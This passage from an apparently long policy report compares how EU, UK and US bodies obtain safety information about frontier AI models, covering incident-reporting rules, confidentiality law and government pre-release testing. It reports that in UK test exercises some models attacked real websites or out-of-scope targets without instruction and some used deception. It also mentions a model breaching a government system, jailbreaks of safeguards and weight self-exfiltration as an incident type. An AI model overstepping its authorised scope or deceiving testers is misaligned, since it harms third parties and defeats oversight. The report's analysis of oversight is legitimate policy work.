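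The Act is less helpful to a developer that reports its own infringement. Article 101 requires the Commission, when setting a fine, to consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the developer has made. Unlike the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, the article doesn't provide for a lower penalty in return for self-reporting. The Commission could still be lenient in a particular case, but a developer has to decide whether to report before knowing if the Commission will be.

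The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the gap was meant to give developers time to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. The Commission did not have the detailed rules for using these powers until the procedural regulation came into force on 10 August.

### What developers report without a request

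The AI Office should receive much of its information without having to demand it. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the Act. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and calls Meta the best-known company that has not signed. Developers may show compliance by other means, but the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more requests for information.

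The Code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) applies to developers of the most capable models. Its central document is the Model Report, in which the developer explains what risks it found and why it considers them acceptable. The report also has to cover developments that could change the overall risks, such as a new way of improving capabilities or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. The developer has to explain its choice of outside evaluators or justify not having any.

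Signatories give the AI Office this report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send a shorter version straight away and the full one up to 15 business days later. For their most capable models, signatories update the report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities haven't changed or a more capable model is less than a month away. They also update it when something, such as a near miss or a new test method, seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. They keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years and hand them over on request.

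These duties partly reduce the incentive not to look for bad results. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before release, so a developer that skips an awkward test may be breaking its commitments even if it has no bad result to hide. But the developer still does much of the work of identifying risks and designing tests, and the AI Office needs enough skilled staff to notice what is missing. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would have these duties. They warned that the Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, could cover hundreds of models within a few years. The AI Office would probably read each report less carefully if it had to read hundreds.

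The Code allows a developer to redact a Model Report only where national security laws require it. If the results of the classified tests under Executive Order 14409 are also classified, an American developer that knows them may have to leave them out of the report it sends to the AI Office. The office might then receive a full account of a model's chemistry skills but only a partial account of its hacking skills. It would still learn something about the hacking skills from the developer's own cyber tests.

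### Reporting incidents

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code sets the deadlines. The first report is due within two days if a model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights outside the developer's control. It is due within ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns of the model's involvement or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

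If the OpenAI model in the Australian case had broken into a European ministry's files instead, and the breach had counted as serious, the Code would have given the company five days to report it after learning of it. Such a deadline is less useful when a company is slow to notice a breach. To reduce this problem, the Code requires signatories to check media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other outsiders to report problems.

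In the US, AI developers must report incidents mainly under state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, they must report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. Both laws allow civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, far below the EU's maximum.

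The federal government published a voluntary alternative on 16 October 2026, when NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents, meaning models that act with little supervision. According to ExecutiveGov, the document draws on CAISSI's experience of testing advanced models. In National Law Review's summary, companies should first make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily tell CAISSI and an NSA centre about incidents and near misses.

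| Channel | What triggers a report | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Act and the Code | Serious incident involving a model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services |
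| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| US federal practices | An agent's significant uninstructed action, or a near miss | No deadline, as reporting is voluntary | CAISSI and the NSA |

The EU and US federal channels would receive reports of different events. The federal practices cover agents that depart from their instructions, whether or not anyone is harmed. If an agent escapes its test environment and a guard process stops it a minute later, CAISSI would like to be told. Under the Code, the same event might appear only as background to a serious incident or as a reason to update the Model Report. But if a criminal tricks an agent into shutting down a hospital's computers, the Code would require a report within days, while the federal definition would not count the event as an AI control incident because it treats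 the action as instructed.

The American definition seems better for learning what models can do, because near misses are probably more common than disasters and show a new ability before it does damage. Its weakness is that developers decide whether to report. National Law Review still expects the practices to become a benchmark of reasonable conduct and to shape contracts and lawsuits. That would put some pressure on companies to follow them, but it might also make their lawyers more careful about what a voluntary report says, since an injured party could later ask to see it.

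### How each government protects what it receives

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect business secrets, including source code. The article, available on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* page, also requires authorities to request only data that they strictly need, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the reason is to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Article 78 took effect before most of the Act, as KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) noted, so the duty of confidentiality applied before the power to demand information did. The same protection covers information that signatories send under the Code.

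But secrecy under the Act is conditional. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, note that Article 78 incorporates the exceptions in EU trade-secrets law, which allow some disclosures in the public interest. They also cite *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data-protection case in which the Court of Justice ruled that a company could not defeat a request for information simply by calling the information a trade secret, and that an authority had to weigh each claim. Margoni and King argue for the same approach to AI, with the developer proving that it needs secrecy and a public authority deciding. They focus mainly on public summaries of training data, and it isn't clear how far a court would extend their argument to other material, such as records of failed safety tests.

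The procedural regulation already works much as they recommend. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, and a company that misses it may lose the protection. The Commission can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so. It must first give the company a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing the secret.

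A developer that faces a fine has a right to see the evidence, which may include documents from its competitors. The regulation normally restricts the unredacted file to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not show it to their client. If one of them goes to work for the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, the Commission must be told. Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for such a case agrees in advance to this access. A developer that used its own laboratory results to warn the Commission about a dangerous ability in a rival's model would therefore have to accept that the rival's advisers might read those results.

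In the UK, the main legal threat to secrecy is a request from the public. UK AISI is part of a ministry, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to what it holds. Section 41 exempts information obtained from someone else if the supplier could sue for breach of confidence over its release. This should cover most of what a developer hands over, but probably less of what UK AISI discovers for itself, since a test score produced by its own staff didn't come from the developer. To withhold its own findings, the ministry would need other exemptions, such as those for commercial interests and national security, and would usually have to weigh the harm of disclosure against the public interest. The developer can give its opinion, but the ministry decides, subject to appeal.

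American law gives developers somewhat firmer protection. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) the Supreme Court held that this covers information that a company normally keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. An agreement with CAISI can provide that assurance. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal business secrets without legal authority. Under a cooperative research agreement, the government may also withhold some results of the joint work for up to five years. These results can include the testers' findings, which British law protects less well.

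### Whether findings can reach the people who enforce

These secrecy rules mostly keep developers' information from the public and competitors. A developer that fears a fine will also want to know whether the technical staff who read its report can pass it to colleagues who open enforcement cases.

In Brussels, evaluators can pass their findings to enforcement staff, since neither Article 78 nor the procedural regulation bars it. Article 78 lists the effective conduct of inspections and investigations among the things confidentiality is meant to protect, so enforcement is a reason for secrecy rather than a threat to it. Article 93 allows the Commission to demand changes when an evaluation raises serious concern, which requires the evaluators' findings to reach the people who decide on measures. An invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period for imposing a fine, which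 suggests that the dialogue legally counts as part of an investigation.

Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice, though it notes that EU data-protection law takes a similar approach to data breaches and that reporting one doesn't automatically lead to sanctions. Even if the provision holds, the Commission can still use the facts in a report to open a case. A report must include a root-cause analysis, with any safeguard failures, which is roughly what an investigator would ask for first.

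In the UK, whether UK AISI can pass a developer's results to a regulator depends mainly on what the developer negotiated. The Freedom of Information Act governs disclosure to the public and contains little about sharing between parts of government. If UK AISI promised to use a result only for research, the law of confidence may prevent it from giving the result to a regulator, although courts can allow a disclosure that serves the public interest. Without such a promise, the institute's stated policy is to share findings with regulators where appropriate. The UK has no general AI regulator, so the immediate risk to a developer is smaller than in the EU, but it would grow if Parliament created one. How well an earlier promise of confidence would then protect a developer would depend on its wording, which outsiders haven't seen.

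The clearest protection against regulators using what companies report is in a US law on cyber incidents, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It covers certain companies that report hacking incidents to CISA. Federal, state and local governments generally may not use information obtained solely through such a report to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. The report itself also cannot be used as evidence in court. The ban on regulatory use does not apply where a regulator has agreed to accept the same report in place of its own. An AI developer would benefit only if the law covered it and the event counted as a cyber incident. The voluntary practices of October 2026, as National Law Review summarises them, contain no similar promise for reports to CAISSI or the NSA.

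In California, companies report to the emergency office and the attorney general brings the lawsuits, but the law doesn't stop the office from sharing the reports with the attorney general. It exempts the reports from public-records requests but lets the office pass them to other state agencies and the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. China's 2023 measures require officials to keep commercial secrets confidential but don't separate those who test a service from those who can suspend it.

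EU law also restricts which foreign bodies the Commission can share confidential findings with. Article 78 allows it to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" abroad that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. Neither UK AISI nor NIST is a regulator, so on a literal reading the Commission could send a confidential Model Report to a foreign data-protection authority but not to the two institutes best able to understand it. The article also leaves room for authorities to spread warnings, including across borders, so a warning about an urgent danger might still reach the institutes. A developer can avoid the restriction by sending the same report to the Commission, UK AISI and NIST itself.

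The Commission could also build a firewall without new legislation, for example by promising not to use certain voluntary reports to open cases. The law lets the AI Office's safety and compliance units talk to each other, but readers can't tell from the law whether they do, or how often the safety staff hold something back so that a developer keeps talking to them. The Commission can demand weights and employee-level access, but it may settle for an ordinary programming interface to avoid months of argument. Its first cases may show whether it does. The London body has no legal right to a model, but that is little evidence of how many developers have refused to provide one.

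## What research-only institutes have been shown, 2023 to 2026

The British government obtained its first promises of access in May 2023, before it had an institute. According to Time's *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025), Prime Minister Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at a Downing Street meeting to let a new government task force test their models before release. In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

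The two sides had negotiated that wording but not the technical details. Access might have meant a copy of the weights on secure government computers, where officials could test a model's knowledge of nuclear secrets, or a link to a model on the developer's machines, where the developer could watch the tests. The government asked for the weights, and the companies would not consider it. The weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions protecting their systems from thieves, and handing weights to one government would invite requests from others, including undemocratic ones. Fear of punishment can't explain this refusal, because the task force had no power to punish anyone.

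Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to giving UK AISI pre-release access to their latest models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024). Neither the government nor the companies published detailed terms, so outsiders didn't know which models the commitment covered or how long before release developers had to provide them.

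### The dispute over missing access

Six months after the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wrote that the voluntary agreements were "fraying". Citing press reports, it said that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the pre-release access it had requested for their latest models. It did not name the three. The institute was already arguing that Parliament should give UK AISI the power to demand models and block their release, and the failure supported that argument.

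The public record at the time was incomplete. In January 2025, Time reported that UK AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said the test had found no significant new risks. Google released the model in early 2024, so the test came before the dispute, and Google may well have been the one developer that cooperated. Although the test reflected well on both sides, the public did not learn of it for about a year.

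The Ada Lovelace Institute also criticized the quality of the access. Testers could usually only send prompts through a programming interface, and they couldn't inspect the training data. They might also test a different version of a model from the one the public got, which matters because small changes to a product can undo its safety features. A regulator would have the same problem with versions, but it could demand the later one.

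In June 2024, UK AISI tested a nearly final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its results with the US institute. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that the testers probably had the shallowest possible access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper and its documentation said that a technique for getting the model to answer without refusing was internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn safety filters down or off. The inference from Anthropic's silence resembles that of Grossman's buyer, who assumes the worst when a seller won't say how many apples are in the box. It is reasonable, but companies also leave out details for mundane reasons.

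UK AISI's first published results concerned models that anyone could already use. *Our fourth progress report*, from May 2024, gave headline findings from an April exercise covering cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act without supervision. By October, the institute had reported results for four models and said it had conducted "several pre-deployment tests".

The memoranda that gave the US institute access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from August 2024 are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. When it announced them in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST promised that the US institute would work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

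### What the joint tests measured

The institutes used this access in late 2024 to jointly test two models before release. Their reports remain the most detailed public accounts of how such tests work.

The first model was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) separately tested its skills in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards resisted attack. They began with a practice set of tasks, checked the results for faults that might have held the model back, and adjusted their prompts and software before running the full tests. In many of these, the model worked as an agent with tools such as a command line.

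On multiple-choice questions about practical biology, the model without tools scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With tools, it beat the experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. A tester who could only chat with the model would have missed this ability.

The American institute took its biology questions from a public test set. UK AISI ran its own biology tests and withheld the findings, without giving a reason in the report. The published biology results therefore covered only questions that any researcher could have asked the model after release. Both institutes gave Anthropic initial findings before the launch, and the full report came out four weeks after it.

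The second model was OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The version that US AISI and UK AISI (2024) received lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public model and made mistakes when using tools and formatting its answers. The missing safeguards probably made it easier to see what the model could do, while the faults made it harder. The testers adapted their software to recover from errors, ran the full tests, found more problems and ran the full tests again. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

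The two institutes' hacking tests ranked o1 differently against older models. In the American test of 40 challenges, with ten attempts at each, o1 solved 45 percent and the best older model solved 35 percent. The British test had 47 challenges, 32 of them private. At the level of a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79 percent and the best older model solved 90 percent. At the next level up, both solved 46 percent. A government with only the American results might have concluded that o1 was the most capable model at hacking so far, while one with only the British results would have seen no advance.

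Both reports describe the access period only as "limited". They say that ordinary users, with more time, would probably get more out of the models, and that the testers spent much less than it would have cost to pay people to do the tasks. The scores are therefore better read as minimum estimates of what the models could do.

Neither report mentions any change the developer made in response. OpenAI's system card for o1, the safety document that accompanies a launch, says that the institutes tested a version of the model but does not give the results.

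### From sixteen models to more than thirty

In November 2024, UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* reported that the institute had tested 16 models, including some already on sale. Time counted at least three tests of leading models before launch, and the accounts that name models list four by the end of the year: Gemini Ultra, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1. There may also have been undisclosed tests.

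UK AISI said it could not publish all its results because they often contained sensitive material. According to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024), the institute attributed developers' cooperation to its own "world leading" expertise and hoped that legislation would make it easier to work with more companies. The government was then planning to put the institute on a statutory footing, which UK AISI called a critical step towards the power and independence it needed, but the institute still has no statutory powers.

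The latest total is more than 30 models tested, according to *Britain sets AI safety standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA. The figure is a minimum, so the pace of testing may not have slowed since the first year. It can't be compared with CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations, because one model can go through several.

UK AISI drew on two years of this work for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* summarises its main findings:

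- Models completed about half of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from under 10 percent two years earlier, and one model completed an expert-level task for the first time.
- The length of hacking task that models could finish without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.
- Some models did better than PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge in biology and chemistry.
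- UK AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats a model's safety rules across the board, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations.

Trends of this kind suit a body that relies on developers' goodwill. The government and the public learn how fast models are improving, and no developer has an awkward result published beside its name just before a launch. But a customer or a foreign regulator can't use a trend to decide whether a particular model is dangerous. Trends also go out of date quickly. By May 2026, UK AISI was reporting that the length of hacking tasks had been doubling "every few months" and that the doubling had sped up.

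### What developers changed

The clearest evidence that tests led to changes concerns safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes both institutes' tests of its "constitutional classifiers", filters that detect and block attempts to get round a model's safety rules. The institutes received several early versions and attacked them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. Anthropic says their findings helped it strengthen the filters, and that it kept giving the institutes access to newer versions.

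OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is a similar account. NIST said the two companies' posts described "concrete security improvements" from CAISI's work with UK AISI. CEPA adds that OpenAI fixed vulnerabilities found in GPT-5 before releasing it.

All these accounts come from, or rely on, the companies and institutes involved, which have an interest in describing the work as useful. Anthropic's repeated sharing of new versions is somewhat better evidence than its praise, because a company under pressure to launch has little reason to keep giving them to testers who find nothing. But outsiders can't tell how serious the flaws were or whether Anthropic's own staff would soon have found them. None of the accounts describes a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of an institute's findings.

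UK AISI says this work is meant to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems. Breaking a filter serves both purposes, since the government learns that the filter is weak and the developer learns how to repair it. Finding a dangerous skill in the underlying model does less for the second purpose, because the developer may be unable to remove the skill without making the model worse at things customers want.

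### Tests with safeguards off

By 2026, testers were often examining models without their usual safeguards. CAISI announced in May that it had signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated its earlier ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI said the agreements provide for tests in classified settings and let experts from other parts of government take part. That could settle the question, left open in 2023, of whether officials could test a model's knowledge of state secrets without the developer watching. CAISI did not say how many classified tests it had carried out.

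UK AISI's August 2026 report on AI agents shows how much governments can learn from testing models with safeguards off, and how such testing can go wrong. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, reports that in July researchers gave models hacking exercises with many restrictions lifted and open access to the internet. In 10 of 122 cases, the models went beyond the simulated targets and acted against real websites without being told to. Some, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, also used deception. None of the attempts caused harm. The newspaper writes of 122 AI systems, but the figure must refer to test runs, since UK AISI had tested only a few dozen models in its history.

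Only months earlier, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* had said that no model tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour of this kind. The change may reflect newer models, the open internet connection, or both. Either way, UK AISI learned something about the models' behaviour that exam questions would not have revealed.

The institute admitted it should not have allowed unrestricted internet access without closer supervision. It suspended part of its testing, tightened its controls and reported the incident to the National Cyber Security Centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator. So a research-only body did report to a regulator about a test of developers' models, though the report concerned its own conduct. Developers might also conclude that lending a model without safeguards is risky, even to a friendly borrower.

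In September, UK AISI reported on its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for an earlier OpenAI model. UK AISI published this unflattering result about a named product within weeks of the launch. Needing a developer's goodwill evidently doesn't always stop an institute from publishing unfavorable results, although UK AISI's published findings may still be milder than its unpublished ones.

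| Model or exercise | Institute | Before or after release | Time allowed | Depth of access | Made public | Known changes by developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | UK AISI | Before | — | — | Press report about a year later | — |
| Public models, April 2024 | UK AISI | After | — | Models already available | Headline results | — |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | UK AISI | Before | — | Nearly final version, probably with safeguards on | The fact of the test | — |
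| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Both | Before | "Limited period" | Pre-release version, run as an agent with tools | Joint report, without British biology results | — |
| o1 | Both | Before | "Limited period" | Early version with some safeguards missing | Joint report | — |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Both | Before | — | Several early versions of the filters | Anthropic's summary | Stronger filters |
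| GPT-5 | UK AISI | Before | — | — | Summary in CEPA's article | Fixed vulnerabilities |
| Over 40 evaluations to May 2026 | CAISI | Both | — | Safeguards often reduced or removed | The total | — |
| Agent exercises, July 2026 | UK AISI | — | One run stopped after about an hour | Many restrictions lifted, open internet | Institute's report | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Before | — | Cyber filters off | Institute's report | — |

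A dash marks a detail missing from the accounts described above.

### Whether access became deeper

On the whole, the institutes' access to models grew. In May 2024, they usually sent prompts to a finished or nearly finished model. By the end of that year they had worked with an early version of o1, in 2025 they were testing successive versions of a developer's filters, and in 2026 developers were often removing safeguards for them. The number of companies with agreements with the American institute rose from two to five.

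The trend is less steady than that sequence suggests. Google DeepMind was already letting some outside testers turn filters off by mid-2024, so the main change by 2026 may have been how often testers got access that deep. None of the accounts describes a developer handing over model weights, which the British government had originally requested. UK AISI's access also became less certain in September 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) said that the institute reportedly would not get to test new models from either company, and that Anthropic had declined to submit one for the second time in a month. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said that the White House wanted American agencies to review the models first.

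The theory that legislative threats secure access fits the British record poorly, since access deepened in 2025 even though the promised legislation didn't arrive. It fits the American record no better, since three more developers signed agreements under an administration that describes its centre as a defence against burdensome regulation. But these developers also sell in Europe, where the Commission was about to gain its powers, and they may have wanted good relations with a US government that buys their products and could restrict them. The dates alone can't establish which of these motives led them to sign.

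The benefits to developers are easier to see. The institutes supply skilled testers who try to break safeguards before criminals do. They also have expertise that companies can't easily hire. For the o1 test, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts and judged how realistic the hacking tasks were. CEPA reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called outside testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". Companies can also mention government tests in their launch documents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2024, although UK AISI insists that its tests are not safety certificates.

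In the reporting model's terms, B was large for safeguards, and L was small because developers can usually repair a hole in a filter without delaying the product for long. The theory predicts that developers will share generously in such cases, whatever the fines, but will be reluctant to share when the government can offer little help and the finding might prevent a launch.

The record contains almost nothing about such findings. In nearly every case above, the developer supplied a model or a filter and the institute discovered the flaws. These cases show that developers gave institutes access, but not that they disclosed what they already knew. A developer that lends a model to testers for two weeks may still not tell them about an alarming result from its own laboratory, or about an agent that escaped its controls during training. The Australian government, which had an institute by then,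 did not learn for months that an OpenAI model had broken into a government system.

### Missing refusals and missing comparisons

Neither institute publishes a list of the models it has asked for and failed to get. The public learned of the refusals of 2024 and September 2026 from the press. If developers offered eight models out of ten and held back the two with the worst weapons results, the institute would record eight successful tests, and its published trends would look reassuring. The institute would know it had asked for ten, but readers of its reports would not. Publishing a count of requests and refusals would reveal few secrets, although an institute that depends on developers may hesitate to embarrass them.

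Developers influence even the tests that take place. They choose which version to supply, and the o1 case shows that an early version can have weaker safeguards and be less capable than the product. They also decide how long before launch testers can start. An institute that gets a model a week before launch may be able to confirm that a known attack still works, but it has little chance of discovering a new one, and the developer has little time to fix anything. No account of the tests described here gives the number of days testers had before launch. Executive Order 14409 sets a period of up to 30 days for American cyber tests, but the White House has kept the full framework secret since completing it in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

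Public promises of openness have not filled these gaps. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, in a letter from the campaign group PauseAI, of breaking that promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*. The letter concerned what Google had told the public. It doesn't show that UK AISI knew too little about the model, because the institute may have had a full account that was not made public.

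The changes that developers make are just as hard to trace. Time reported in 2025 that UK AISI often disclosed neither its results nor whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. A missing entry in the table's last column could mean that the institute found nothing, that the developer ignored what it found, or that the developer fixed the problem without announcing it. CAISI, the American centre, said in May 2026 that its agreements were leading to "voluntary product improvements", but it gave no examples and has since stopped publishing its research.

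Even a complete list of tests and refusals would leave the effect of institutional design uncertain, because for most of these years there was no regulator to compare the institutes with. Until the Commission's powers took effect in August 2026, developers that wanted a government's help with testing could turn only to the research-only bodies in London and Washington. The developers' cooperation with those bodies doesn't show what they would have told a regulator with equally skilled staff. The two designs have operated side by side for only a few months, during which the White House has been discouraging developers from giving one of the bodies early access.

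## How London and Brussels obtained information about the same models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected technology and security firms access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair flaws before criminals found them. UK AISI tested the model that month. The EU had to wait until September, when it received a later version. This case is the closest so far to a direct comparison of the two designs.

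### Claude Mythos, from April to September

According to CEPA, UK AISI published its evaluation of Mythos within a week and warned that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. CEPA describes the institute as the only non-American body that Anthropic let judge the model's safety.

The Commission made slower progress. By a press briefing in May, it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, called the exchanges good but would not speculate about access. He avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos. It is therefore unclear how much of the early delay came from Anthropic's reluctance and how much from the Commission not asking.

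In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, asking for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access. According to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, a parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice.

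In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of that access. Mint reported in June that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share the model. The White House restricted foreign access to Mythos and to another Anthropic model, Fable. It later eased the restrictions, but the position of foreign institutions remained unsettled. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it.

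The delay was five months from the first announcement of Mythos and more than three months from Anthropic's proposal. Selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months before the EU did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The five-month figure best reflects how long the EU went without testing any version itself.

Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the Commission said ENISA would not get. UK AISI did not receive it either, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Business Standard. London therefore no longer had an advantage over Brussels for this version, while the White House wanted American agencies to examine new models first.

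ENISA gained access too late to use it for its main report of the year, the 2026 assessment of EU cybersecurity, which covers the two years to July. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) notes that the assessment's threat rating does not yet account for AI, because ENISA is still evaluating the effect. UK AISI had published a warning about Mythos in April, but ENISA could hardly have done so as quickly because it did not have the model.

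### OpenAI's unprompted offer

In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, on its own initiative. The Commission welcomed the offer but had not decided which body should get access. Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department, DG Connect, as candidates.

Mint reported in June that the EU had secured access in May but did not say which body received it. ENISA seems the most likely recipient. By September, ENISA had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). None of these accounts describes the AI Office testing a model from either company.

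OpenAI had good reasons to make the offer, even if it expected little help from Brussels in return. The Commission would gain its powers in less than three months, and goodwill might be useful then. The offer also made Anthropic look uncooperative, and Regnier publicly presented OpenAI's offer as the ideal outcome for the other talks.

But OpenAI gave the UK access to Astra earlier than the EU. UK AISI tested the model before its launch on 3 September. ENISA obtained access about a week after the launch, Clubic reports, a short delay compared with the wait for Mythos.

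| Model | UK AISI | EU |
|---|---|---|
| First version of Claude Mythos, April | Tested it and published within a week | No access |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber, May | — | Access in May, probably for ENISA |
| Claude Mythos 5, with selected partners from about June | — | ENISA testing it by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No access | No access |
| GPT-6 Astra, launched 3 September | Pre-release version with cyber filters off | ENISA, about a week after launch |

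A dash marks access that the accounts above do not describe.

### The first binding requests

The Commission first used its new powers to ask for information. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that by 26 August it had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) called the requests a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation. In October, Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

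The safety inquiry was probably smaller than the figure of more than 30 companies suggests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies and the safety questions went to selected developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them. So a developer that talks to Brussels informally may receive fewer formal demands, which gives it a reason to keep talking.

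The safety questions covered information that is hard to obtain by testing a model. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, how they monitor use after release, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations. Answers about the recommendations could fill a large gap in the British record, which rarely shows whether a developer acted on UK AISI's findings. But the public may not see them. The New Indian Express reported in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that Regnier declined to give details of what companies had handed over.

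The Commission has also sought information from sources other than the companies' managers. It can interview company staff during investigations, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). In the reporting model, these measures raise d, the chance of discovering information that a developer has withheld.

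### What OpenAI and Anthropic said about their incidents

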